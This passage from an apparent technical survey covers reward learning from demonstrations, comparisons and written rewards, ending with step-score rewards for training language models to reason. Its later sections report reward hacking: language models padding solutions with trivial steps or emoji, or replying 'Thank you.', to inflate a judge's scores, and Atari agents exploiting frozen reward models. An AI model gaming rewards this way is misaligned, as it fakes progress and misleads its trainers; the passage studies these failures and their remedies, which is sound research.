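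The robot still has to act under this uncertainty. Suppose it draws three candidate rewards with lava weights of −5, 0 and 5. If it plans for the average, it treats lava as harmless and takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst candidate at each step, which here penalises lava by 5, so it goes around. Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. Measuring rewards against typical behaviour on the training map worked best.

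In the simple version of the experiment, this robot entered the lava much less often than one that optimised the reward as written. In another version, two sensors always agreed during training but not afterwards. The robot learned not to rely on either sensor alone, and went to a target that both recognised.

In a harder version, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. The written reward was a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, and the robot still mostly avoided the lava. When the reward instead relied on a classifier that sorted every square into one of those three types, all the robots did worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

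Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this kind of caution has a drawback, since their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They also wrote or generated all the rewards themselves, so the experiments don't test whether real designers make mistakes in the way the formula assumes.

The same reasoning applies to the plug. Suppose the designer wrote the distance reward while picturing a plug hanging over an open socket. In that setting the distance reward leads to insertion, so the designer could sensibly write it whether they wanted closeness or insertion. The two explanations remain about equally likely, and a demonstration that starts outside the wall can then distinguish between them.

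Later work tries to get more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the program combines them as independent pieces of evidence, so the designer doesn't have to find one formula that works in every environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the program proposes new environments, chosen so that the designer's next reward will help identify the true one. For insertion, it might propose a plug that starts outside the wall.

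### When the two kinds of evidence disagree

Combining a written reward with a demonstration is easy if one explanation fits both, but much harder if each strongly supports a different answer. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say this to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in at the last moment.

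The standard approach is to multiply the likelihoods. Suppose pasta is also available, and the three foods are initially equally likely to be Alice's favourite. Her words have a likelihood of 0.9 if she prefers toast, 0.1 if she prefers pasta and 0.001 if she prefers cake. For her habits, the figures for toast and cake are swapped. The products are 0.0009 for toast, 0.0009 for cake and 0.01 for pasta, so the program becomes 85% sure that Alice prefers pasta, even though her words favour toast and her habits favour cake. The arithmetic is correct, but at least one of the likelihoods is based on a bad model of Alice.

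Adding the two rewards can have a similar result. If one gives 3 for cake and 2 for pasta, and the other gives 3 for toast and 2 for pasta, the sum is highest for pasta.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which mixes the behaviour that two rewards produce instead of mixing the rewards numerically. It takes one reward from each source and picks a random proportion, say 30%. It then simulates a set of trajectories, 30% of them from an agent that follows the first reward and the rest from an agent that follows the second. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds a single reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this with other proportions produces a range of possible rewards.

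They proved that an agent following any reward in this range has average feature totals that are a blend of the two original agents' totals. So, under the true reward, it never does worse than the worse of those two agents. This is the best guarantee possible without knowing which source to trust, but if both rewards are bad, the result will be bad too.

The guarantee also has a drawback, because the true reward may lie outside the range. This could happen if each source is right about some features and wrong about others. A broader version of the method therefore also considers rewards that take some weights from one source and some from the other.

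The two methods lead to different behavior in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo any of these steps. One reward gives 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gives 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. The researchers combined each method with a planner that avoids closing off options. With MIRD, the sensible choice is to make dough, because both cake and toast need it. With the broader version, the agent leaves the flour alone, because both 3s might be mistakes, in which case pasta would be best.

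When a person's instruction conflicts with their past choices, the agent should ask what they want. Suppose Alice tells an assistant to book the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest, and the choices range from a nine-hour flight for $1 to a one-hour flight for $9. An assistant that considers only those two will never offer a third option, a two-hour flight for $6, which would suit someone who cares moderately about both time and money.

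Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their method only in the toy kitchen. They wrote most of the rewards by hand and inferred one from the state of the room, where a cake on the counter suggested that somebody liked cake. A reward learned from demonstrations could replace either input, but they did not try this.

### Showing and doing

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert is simply doing the task, but an expert who knows that a learner is watching may behave differently. For example, a cook teaching a beginner to cook a chicken might wash their hands with exaggerated care to show that raw meat must not touch other food (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016, *Showing versus Doing*).

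Their model of a teacher builds on the usual model of an observer. The observer sees a demonstration and works out how likely each reward is, on the assumption that the expert is just doing the task. The teacher anticipates this and favours demonstrations that lead the observer to the right answer:

P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P(observer infers the reward | demonstration)^α

The larger α is, the more consistently the teacher picks the clearest demonstration. In the plug example, a person who only wants the plug inserted will start wherever is convenient, probably above the opening. A teacher would do better to start outside the wall, because only the detour distinguishes a reward for insertion from a reward for closeness.

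Ho and colleagues tested the model on people in two experiments. In one, 59 participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, the model predicts that a teacher will choose the path that is harder to confuse with a path to another goal. Participants whose bonus depended on a partner took that path in 1.82 of three attempts on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

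In the other experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some carrying a 2-point penalty. People doing the task went straight to the end, while people demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours and revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned more accurate rewards from the wandering paths than from the direct ones, although it assumed that the participants were simply doing the task.

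That won't always happen. The researchers did not allow the algorithm to give any coloured tile a positive reward. Without this limit, it might have given the safe tiles one because people went back and forth over them. In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can have a special meaning in a demonstration, but only if the demonstrator and the observer both understand that the demonstrator is trying to communicate.

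*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is at the start. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to interpret the human's actions as teaching.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

People can often judge behaviour that they can't perform. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations with such judgements in nine video games. Their agents never saw the score. Each game had between three and nine recorded episodes by an expert player, and an annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. A neural network learned to predict rewards from these comparisons, using a formula of the same kind as the maximum-entropy model:

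P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips.

The agent started by imitating the demonstrations and kept them in its replay buffer, which guided its search. In some experiments, the demonstrations were also evidence about the reward. The program paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and automatically marked the expert's as better.

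In most experiments the annotator was a program that compared clips by their true score, which let the researchers check the learned reward. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. These are some of the average scores with automatic labels from the demonstrations, next to those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm and demonstrations but trained on the real score:

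| Game | Expert player | Learned reward | Real score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents beat the expert at Pong and Enduro, which pure imitation could not have done. In seven of the nine games, about 1,000 comparisons were enough for the agents to outperform imitation. The demonstrations helped most in games where rewards are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained only on comparisons made no progress. But in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly, the demonstrations made the agent perform worse.

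Human annotators did worse than the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because they tried to shape the reward. In Breakout and Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. The annotators also made ordinary mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which were especially harmful in Montezuma's Revenge.

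Learned rewards can have loopholes, just as handwritten ones can. Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This never worked significantly better than learning the reward and the policy together, even though it might seem easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it worked much worse, because the agent found ways to raise the predicted reward while its real score collapsed.

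The problem did not persist when the annotator kept comparing clips during training. As soon as an exploit became common in the agent's play, the annotator saw clips of it, and the resulting judgements corrected the reward. The learned reward was therefore reliable only around behaviour that somebody had judged, much as a written reward is reliable only in the settings its designer considered.

### Asking for the missing demonstration

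Recent work also uses words to fill gaps in demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance from the laptop or was too busy to pay attention to it.

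Merker and colleagues change the exponential model by giving each feature its own β:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are now the features' totals over the trajectory. A feature that the person controls carefully has a high β and varies little between demonstrations. One that the person neglects has a β near zero and varies a lot. To decide how much variation is suspicious, the program compares each feature with simulated demonstrators who do or do not care about it. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork.

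The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from them, it gives that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five extra ones, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features.

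Merker and colleagues also tested the idea with 12 people and a real robot arm. All of them knew the four things that mattered: keeping the cup upright, staying close to the table, and staying away from the laptop and from people. When the robot named the neglected feature, the extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible results. With a plain request for more demonstrations, the reward got worse by 0.018. Letting people watch the robot's current behaviour first was no better, with a drop of 0.016.

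The improvement is small, and the robot in this study always named the right feature, which it would not always do in practice. Still, people who already knew what mattered gave more useful demonstrations when a sentence directed their attention.

*Show or Tell?* describes a teaching game in which the teacher and the learner did not always perceive the same things. This mismatch hurt teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions. When a person refers to "the laptop", the robot needs to recognise the same object, whereas a recorded path around the laptop can be useful even if the person and the robot would describe the scene differently.

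## What demonstrations leave undetermined

A single recorded detour around the socket wall favoured a reward for insertion over one for closeness by 87 to 1, but only because the designer had already narrowed the possible rewards to those two. Without that restriction, the same recording fits countless other rewards. Many are harmless, but some would make a robot behave wrongly as soon as the task or surroundings changed.

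### One detour, many rewards

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every behaviour then has the same return. Under the maximum-entropy model, it gives the detour and waiting at the wall a probability of 0.5 each. The insertion reward gives the detour a probability of 0.96, so after one recording of the detour, the odds favour the insertion reward over the zero reward by only about 1.9 to 1. Five independent recordings of the detour would raise the odds to about 26 to 1, so more recordings do eventually rule out the zero reward.

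No number of recordings can rule out an added potential-based term. For example, suppose shaping is added to the reward of 10 for insertion, with minus the straight-line distance to the bottom as the potential. The plug starts 2 cm from the bottom, so the shaping adds 2 to every return. The return for waiting rises from 0 to 2, and the return for the detour rises from 3.1 to 5.1. The difference between them is unchanged, so the probability of choosing the detour is still 0.96.

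Some of these rewards are better to train on than others, though. With this potential, an agent can still stall at the wall, whereas a potential based on route length would lead it around. Both fit the recording equally well, so the recording gives a program no basis for choosing between them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which differences between rewards remain after unlimited demonstrations. If the expert is noisily rational, meaning that worse actions are exponentially less likely, two kinds remain: a potential-based term, and a change that moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the average.

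A perfect expert reveals less about the reward than a noisy one, because mistakes show how much worse the other actions are. If the expert never makes mistakes, every reward with the same best actions fits the demonstrations equally well. In states the expert never visits, the reward can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there worthwhile.

### When the ambiguity matters

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent works in the same environment as the expert and can find the best policy for its reward. Skalse and colleagues show that the remaining candidates then lead to behaviour that is also best under the true reward. They add that practical algorithms often miss the best policy, in which case it may also be important that the learned reward ranks the other policies correctly.

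The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. In a stiff socket, for example, a firm push might seat the plug half the time and bend a pin the other half. Pushing then has an average reward of 0.5 whether the reward is 1 for a seated plug and 0 for a bent pin, or the reverse. If leaving the plug in the opening is worth 0.3 in both cases, an expert will push under either reward.

In a looser socket, a push seats the plug 90% of the time. Pushing is then worth 0.9 under the first reward but 0.1 under the second, so an agent with the second reward leaves the plug in the opening. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever actions have different effects in the new environment, the demonstrations may not constrain the learned reward for those actions at all. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. If the reward can depend only on the state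 and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

A second source of evidence can help if each source rules out rewards that the other leaves possible. Skalse and colleagues proved that two such sources together always leave fewer possible rewards than either does alone. They suggest collecting data in several environments, because most sources leave similar sets of rewards possible in a single one. For example, one recording of an expert who still pushes in the looser socket would rule out the reward for bent pins.

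Comparisons between short clips are an exception, at least in theory. A clip can start and end anywhere, so a potential-based term doesn't add the same amount to every option. With unlimited comparisons, a program could work out the reward for every step. But this relies on annotators making mistakes at exactly the rates the formula predicts. If they never made mistakes, the comparisons would show which clip was better but not by how much.

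### Separating wants from mistakes

Real people don't make mistakes according to a known formula, so a program has to infer both what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part the *planner*. They point out that any reward at all fits the behaviour if it comes with a suitable planner. These are four explanations for the person who carries the plug around the wall:

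| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| The plug inserted | Sensibly |
| The plug kept out | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | Makes these movements whatever the reward |
| Exactly these movements | Takes whatever gives the most reward right now |

All four explanations predict the same movements. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily distinguish between them, because each can be extended to cover whatever the person does next.

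Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The third and fourth contain hardly anything else, so they are about as short as possible. The second reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, which takes very little extra code.

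A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include how much stronger. Arguments like this support the claim that a realistic explanation is longer, but it remains a conjecture. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, although they argue that any reasonable language gives the same result.

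The maximum-entropy formula has a simple version of the same problem. It contains the product β × return, so reversing the signs of both β and the return leaves every probability unchanged. The conclusion that the person wanted the plug in the socket rather than out of it depends on the designer's choice to make β positive.

That is a very safe assumption about someone who has agreed to insert a plug. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this type *normative* and stress that observation alone cannot supply them. They also think people must share many of them, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. They hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough for data to settle the rest. Some researchers have already begun to infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with the person's preferences.

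The argument is therefore less of a problem for a simple physical task than it sounds. It is more serious for Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but eats cake, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the mistake is what she says or what she eats.

### A slightly wrong model

A designer who makes reasonable assumptions will still get some details wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined which errors matter. With unlimited data, a wrong β is harmless in the standard noisy models. If the program assumes a β twice as large as the true one, it infers rewards half as large, and these rank all policies in the same order. (With only one recording and two fixed candidates, as in the socket example, β still has a large effect on how confident the program should be.)

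A wrong discount factor can be much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true if the program is slightly wrong about how actions affect the environment.

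For example, suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers option A to option B by 1 unit of return, but the program assumes a discount factor of 0.91. The program could fit this preference with a reward that gives A a penalty of 909 now and B a penalty of 1,000 one step later. At 0.91, the later penalty counts as 910, so A is better by 1. At the person's real discount factor, it counts as only 900, so B is better by 9. An agent that uses the learned reward with the correct discount factor therefore chooses the wrong option.

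The example works only because it uses rewards of about −1,000 to explain a preference of 1. A program that penalises rewards of large magnitude, as Ng and Russell's does, would more likely settle on 1 for A and 0 for B, which gives the right answer with either discount factor. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the set of possible rewards, but warn that it must still contain the true reward. Their theorems rule out a guarantee that covers all rewards, but they don't show that a sensible program will usually go this wrong.

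They recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other evidence, such as the comparisons Ibarz and colleagues used. But if every source relies on the same wrong assumption about people, more evidence may make the program more confident in the wrong reward instead of correcting it.

### What people leave out

Some gaps come from the demonstrations themselves. Merker and colleagues' coffee-carrying robot couldn't distinguish indifference from distraction when a person passed the laptop at varying distances. Their formula multiplies a weight, which is zero if the person is indifferent, by β, which is zero if the person is distracted, so the recordings are equally likely either way.

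Their remedy was to have the robot name the neglected feature and ask for more demonstrations. To find it, the robot considers every possible set of neglected features and picks the set that best explains the variation in the recordings.

In the test with a real arm, only the request that named the feature improved the learned reward. Each participant tried all three kinds of request, giving three demonstrations when the neglected feature was distance to a person and three when it was distance to the laptop.

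The improvement depended heavily on the high β that the robot assigned to the named feature in the new recordings. When the researchers weighted all features equally, the same recordings made the reward worse by 0.017. When they used the special weights for all three kinds of request, the differences between the requests were no longer statistically significant. The main benefit may therefore have come from telling the robot what the person was attending to, rather than from the person moving the arm better.

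When the robot named a feature, participants controlled the other features less tightly, but they interpreted the request in different ways. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept the arm as far away as possible, while others brought it closer than before to show what they considered a safe working distance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour and first asking whether the feature matters to the person.

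Showing participants the robot's behaviour had a different weakness, because they often misjudged which feature was causing the trouble. Five participants liked the named feature best, five watching the robot, and two the plain request. Naming the feature did not measurably reduce their workload.

### Copying the wrong cue

Imitation learning copies actions directly, so it does not need to infer a reward, but the recordings then have to show what to do everywhere the agent might go. If a robot arm drifts a few millimetres from the recorded path, it reaches a position that no recording covers. Its next action is likely to be a little worse, which takes it further away. The states it encounters in use therefore differ from those it trained on, a problem called *distributional shift*.

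This shift is especially harmful if the agent has learned the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When that network drives, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to attend to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

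The same thing could happen with the plug. The force on its tip rises once the person starts to push it in, so the force is already high in most recorded steps where the arm is pushing. An arm trained to imitate these steps might learn to push only when the force is high, and then hover over the opening without starting to push.

Causal confusion can make an agent perform worse when it receives more information. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a result from a 2019 study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions in new recordings better than a network without that information, so a designer who tested only on recordings would have chosen it. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

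"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" added the agent's previous action to its observations in two control tasks and three Atari games. This either greatly increased the number of demonstrations the imitators needed or stopped them from succeeding at all.

As a remedy, they first train a single network to imitate the expert using any subset of its inputs, by hiding a random selection each time. Then they run it with different subsets and use the total reward from each episode to estimate which inputs help. In the two control tasks, the agents performed nearly as well after a few dozen episodes as imitators without the misleading input. The method also worked well in the three Atari games, fully closing the gap in two of them.

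This version needs somebody to score the episodes, so it again depends on a written reward, although one total per episode is enough. In another version, the expert says what to do in the situations where the subsets disagree most. This version needed far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert labels the states the learner reaches by itself, but it did not work in the Atari games.

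Later researchers have looked for remedies that need neither a reward nor an expert who is always available. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses agents that learn to repeat their last action, and its method needs only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find misleading inputs, then hides them. This worked on a pole-balancing task and a simple arm. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where a person looked, on the reasonable assumption that people look at what matters.

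None of these has become a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews cases from driving and robotics and finds that, apart from asking an expert during training, which is expensive, each case has needed its own fix. None of these individual fixes has been shown to work on another case.

Inferring a reward helps with part of the problem, because an agent with a reward can practise in places the demonstrations don't cover. Szot and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to reach targets in a larger region than the demonstrations covered. In the hardest tests, a policy that imitated the demonstrations succeeded 35% of the time, while a new policy trained in the larger region on the learned reward succeeded 76% of the time.

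But a reward can also depend on the wrong cue. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood next to it in the demonstrations. A program inferring a reward from the same recordings could just as easily reward closeness to the bowl. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports such errors in rewards learned from comparisons on three robot tasks, even with many comparisons. Comparisons can therefore add to what demonstrations show only if they include cases where the cup and the bowl are apart.

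### A learned reward for hovering

Learned rewards are usually dense, so they can have the same faults as handwritten ones. In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), a discriminator network estimates the probability, D, that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, and the agent and discriminator both keep training until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's.

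One common formula for the reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive. If an arm inserts the plug exactly as the expert does, D is 0.5 and each step earns 0.69. Insertion takes 12 steps and ends the episode, for a total of 8.3. An arm that hovers near the socket looks much less like the expert, with D at perhaps 0.2, and earns only 0.22 per step, but that adds up to 22 over 100 steps. Insertion would earn more only if the discriminator gave hovering a D below about 0.08.

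This is a *survival bias*. The hovering under a handwritten reward had the same cause, because that reward was also positive at every step. Using log D instead makes every reward negative and creates the opposite bias. Inserting the plug then earns a total of −8.3, while dropping it on the first step, with D at 0.01, ends the episode with a higher total of −4.6.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) shows that such biases can prevent an agent from imitating even a perfect expert. They can also make a method look better than it is. In pole balancing, for example, a survival bonus is what the agent needs, but it comes from the choice of reward formula, not from the demonstrations.

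The paper's remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state that continues, and to learn a reward for it as for any other state. If D is 0.5 in that state too, the arm that inserts the plug keeps earning 0.69 per step for the remaining 88 steps and ends with 69, compared with 22 for hovering. With log D, the negative rewards continue after the arm drops the plug, so dropping it no longer avoids them. On several standard tasks, the complete method imitated the expert with far less experience than earlier versions of GAIL needed.

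### A learned reward against a distance formula

A learned reward can have its maximum in the right place and still guide learning poorly. In Szot and colleagues' open navigation task, agents trained on a reward that was high only near the recorded paths eventually got close to the goal from elsewhere, but took three times the usual amount of training.

Szot and colleagues' method learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the goal from every direction. They then made the task harder by adding an obstacle, and gave the method 100 demonstrations. When the reward and the policy trained together, the agent's final average error was 0.08, measured as squared distance from the goal. When the researchers froze the reward and trained a new agent on it, the error rose to 0.62, and to 0.79 from new starting positions. The results varied widely between the three runs, but they fit what Ibarz and colleagues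 found when they froze a learned reward in Atari games.

They also compared the frozen learned reward with two handwritten ones from the new starting positions. Agents trained on a sparse reward for reaching the goal got no closer to it, while those trained on the learned reward did. The best of the three was a dense reward equal to the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal at each step, which takes one line of code.

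The comparison favours the formula in one respect, because its designer already knew where the goal was, while the program had to infer this from the recordings. It also covers only one small task, in which agents could evidently find a way around the obstacle. A U-shaped wall like the one in Trott and colleagues' maze would have been a much harder test for straight-line distance, and recordings of the way around it would have helped more.

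## Step rewards and demonstrations in training language models

Training a language model to reason involves the same choice between a sparse reward and a dense one. For a mathematics problem, the model writes a series of steps and then a final answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the problem plus the steps so far, the action is the next step, and an episode is a complete solution. The designer can reward only a correct final answer, or can also score every step with a second network called a *process reward model*.

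### Rewarding only the final answer

Rewarding the outcome has become the dominant approach, according to *ConsensusBench* (2026). A well-known example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One rule rewarded the model for correct answers, which a program checked by comparing results or running the model's code on tests. The other rewarded it for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The model's single-attempt success rate on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

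R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the algorithm compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a correct answer earns 1 and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every step in a correct solution more likely and every step in a wrong one less likely, including any good steps.

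If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem, just as a robot arm learns nothing if it never finds the socket. R1-Zero avoided this because it started from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text and could solve some of the problems.

### Adding up step scores

A process reward model, here called a judge, learns from solutions with a label on every step. People can write the labels, but this is expensive. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes producing them automatically. Another model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. The trained judge gives every step a score between 0 and 1.

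The obvious way to use the scores is to add them up:

return = α × (sum of step scores) + reward for a correct answer

where α is a weight. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, α was 1 and a correct answer earned 5. With these values, a correct solution of five steps that score 0.9 each earns 4.5 + 5 = 9.5. A wrong solution padded out to 20 easy steps with the same score earns 18. Every step has a positive score, so the model can always earn more by writing another one, just as a robot arm can earn more by hovering near the socket than by finishing.

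Gao and colleagues observed a model collecting reward by adding short steps to its solution. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." and "Solve.", which scored above 0.9. It then continued with single words and an emoji, which scored 0.2 or less but still added to the total. The solution's return was 146.42.

*Clip* and *Delta* are two repairs for step rewards that a model can raise by padding its answer with extra steps. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets nothing and one that scores 0.1 loses 0.7, so adding steps never raises the total reward. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8,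 0.6 and 0.7, they get 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score.

Under Delta, the step rewards always add up to the first step's score, because the later scores cancel, much as intermediate potentials do in potential-based shaping. A solution with a high-scoring first step still earns more, but the difference is at most 1, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems:

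| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers + step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers + step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers + step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers + step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, and performance got worse in later passes. The repairs undid the damage, but the best version gained less than a percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone.

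DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or whole answers. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons: language models exploit them during large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek also objected to step scores because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether it is correct. DeepSeek did use learned rewards for qualities such as helpfulness, which no rule can check, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked exploitation.

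### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute most of the problem to summing the step scores. Their judge can give negative scores, so padding is not the only danger. Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5. If each step's return is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, the returns are 1.4, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5. Training then encourages the first two steps, even though they lead to a mistake. In practice, the judge gave high scores to general remarks about how to approach a problem, and the model learned to make such remarks without solving anything.

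They replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps receive zero. In the example, the first three steps get −0.6 and the last gets 0. This scores a solution by its weakest step, so padding it with extra steps cannot raise the score.

With the sum, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 when the model was trained on checked answers alone. Training with the minimum also took only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

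The best average, 53.3, came from combining step scores with checked answers for a tenth of the problems. This was 5 points higher than with checked answers alone, but 4.5 of those points came from a single benchmark, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

The minimum only delayed the exploitation. Around step 270, the judge's scores kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the judge processes a solution from left to right, so it can give a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows. The minimum is also biased toward solutions with fewer steps, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it.

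### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward for a step as the change it makes in the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. If a model would solve the problem in 30% of attempts from the current point, and in 50% after the next step, the reward for that step is 0.2. Restating the question gets a reward of about zero, and a step that makes success less likely gets a negative one.

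Rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success looks like potential-based shaping without discounting, with that chance as the potential. The intermediate chances cancel in the same way when the step rewards are added up. The final chance is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the total is another copy of the final-answer reward, minus the starting chance.

Setlur and colleagues draw on this theory, but their learning rule departs from it by crediting each step only with the change it makes, not with the changes that later steps make. The terms therefore don't cancel, and the guarantee about the best policy no longer applies. But the model gets feedback specific to each step, including credit for good steps in solutions that fail.

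The chance of success has to come from a different model, called the *prover*. If it came from the model in training, the step rewards would add nothing, because the ordinary learning rule already compares each step with the model's average. A very weak prover fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so neither one's results distinguish good steps from bad ones.

One way to build a prover is to let the original model try K times and count a success if any attempt works. If the model's chance of success on a single attempt is q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises q from 0.1 to 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59. With K = 32, it rises only from 0.97 to nearly 1. When Setlur and colleagues used such provers to guide a search through possible solutions, K = 4 worked best among the values they compared.

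In reinforcement learning with small models as provers, accuracy ended more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training was about six times as sample-efficient. A prover with 2 billion parameters worked best even for training a model with 9 billion. But when the reward was a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, the model learned only to rephrase the question.

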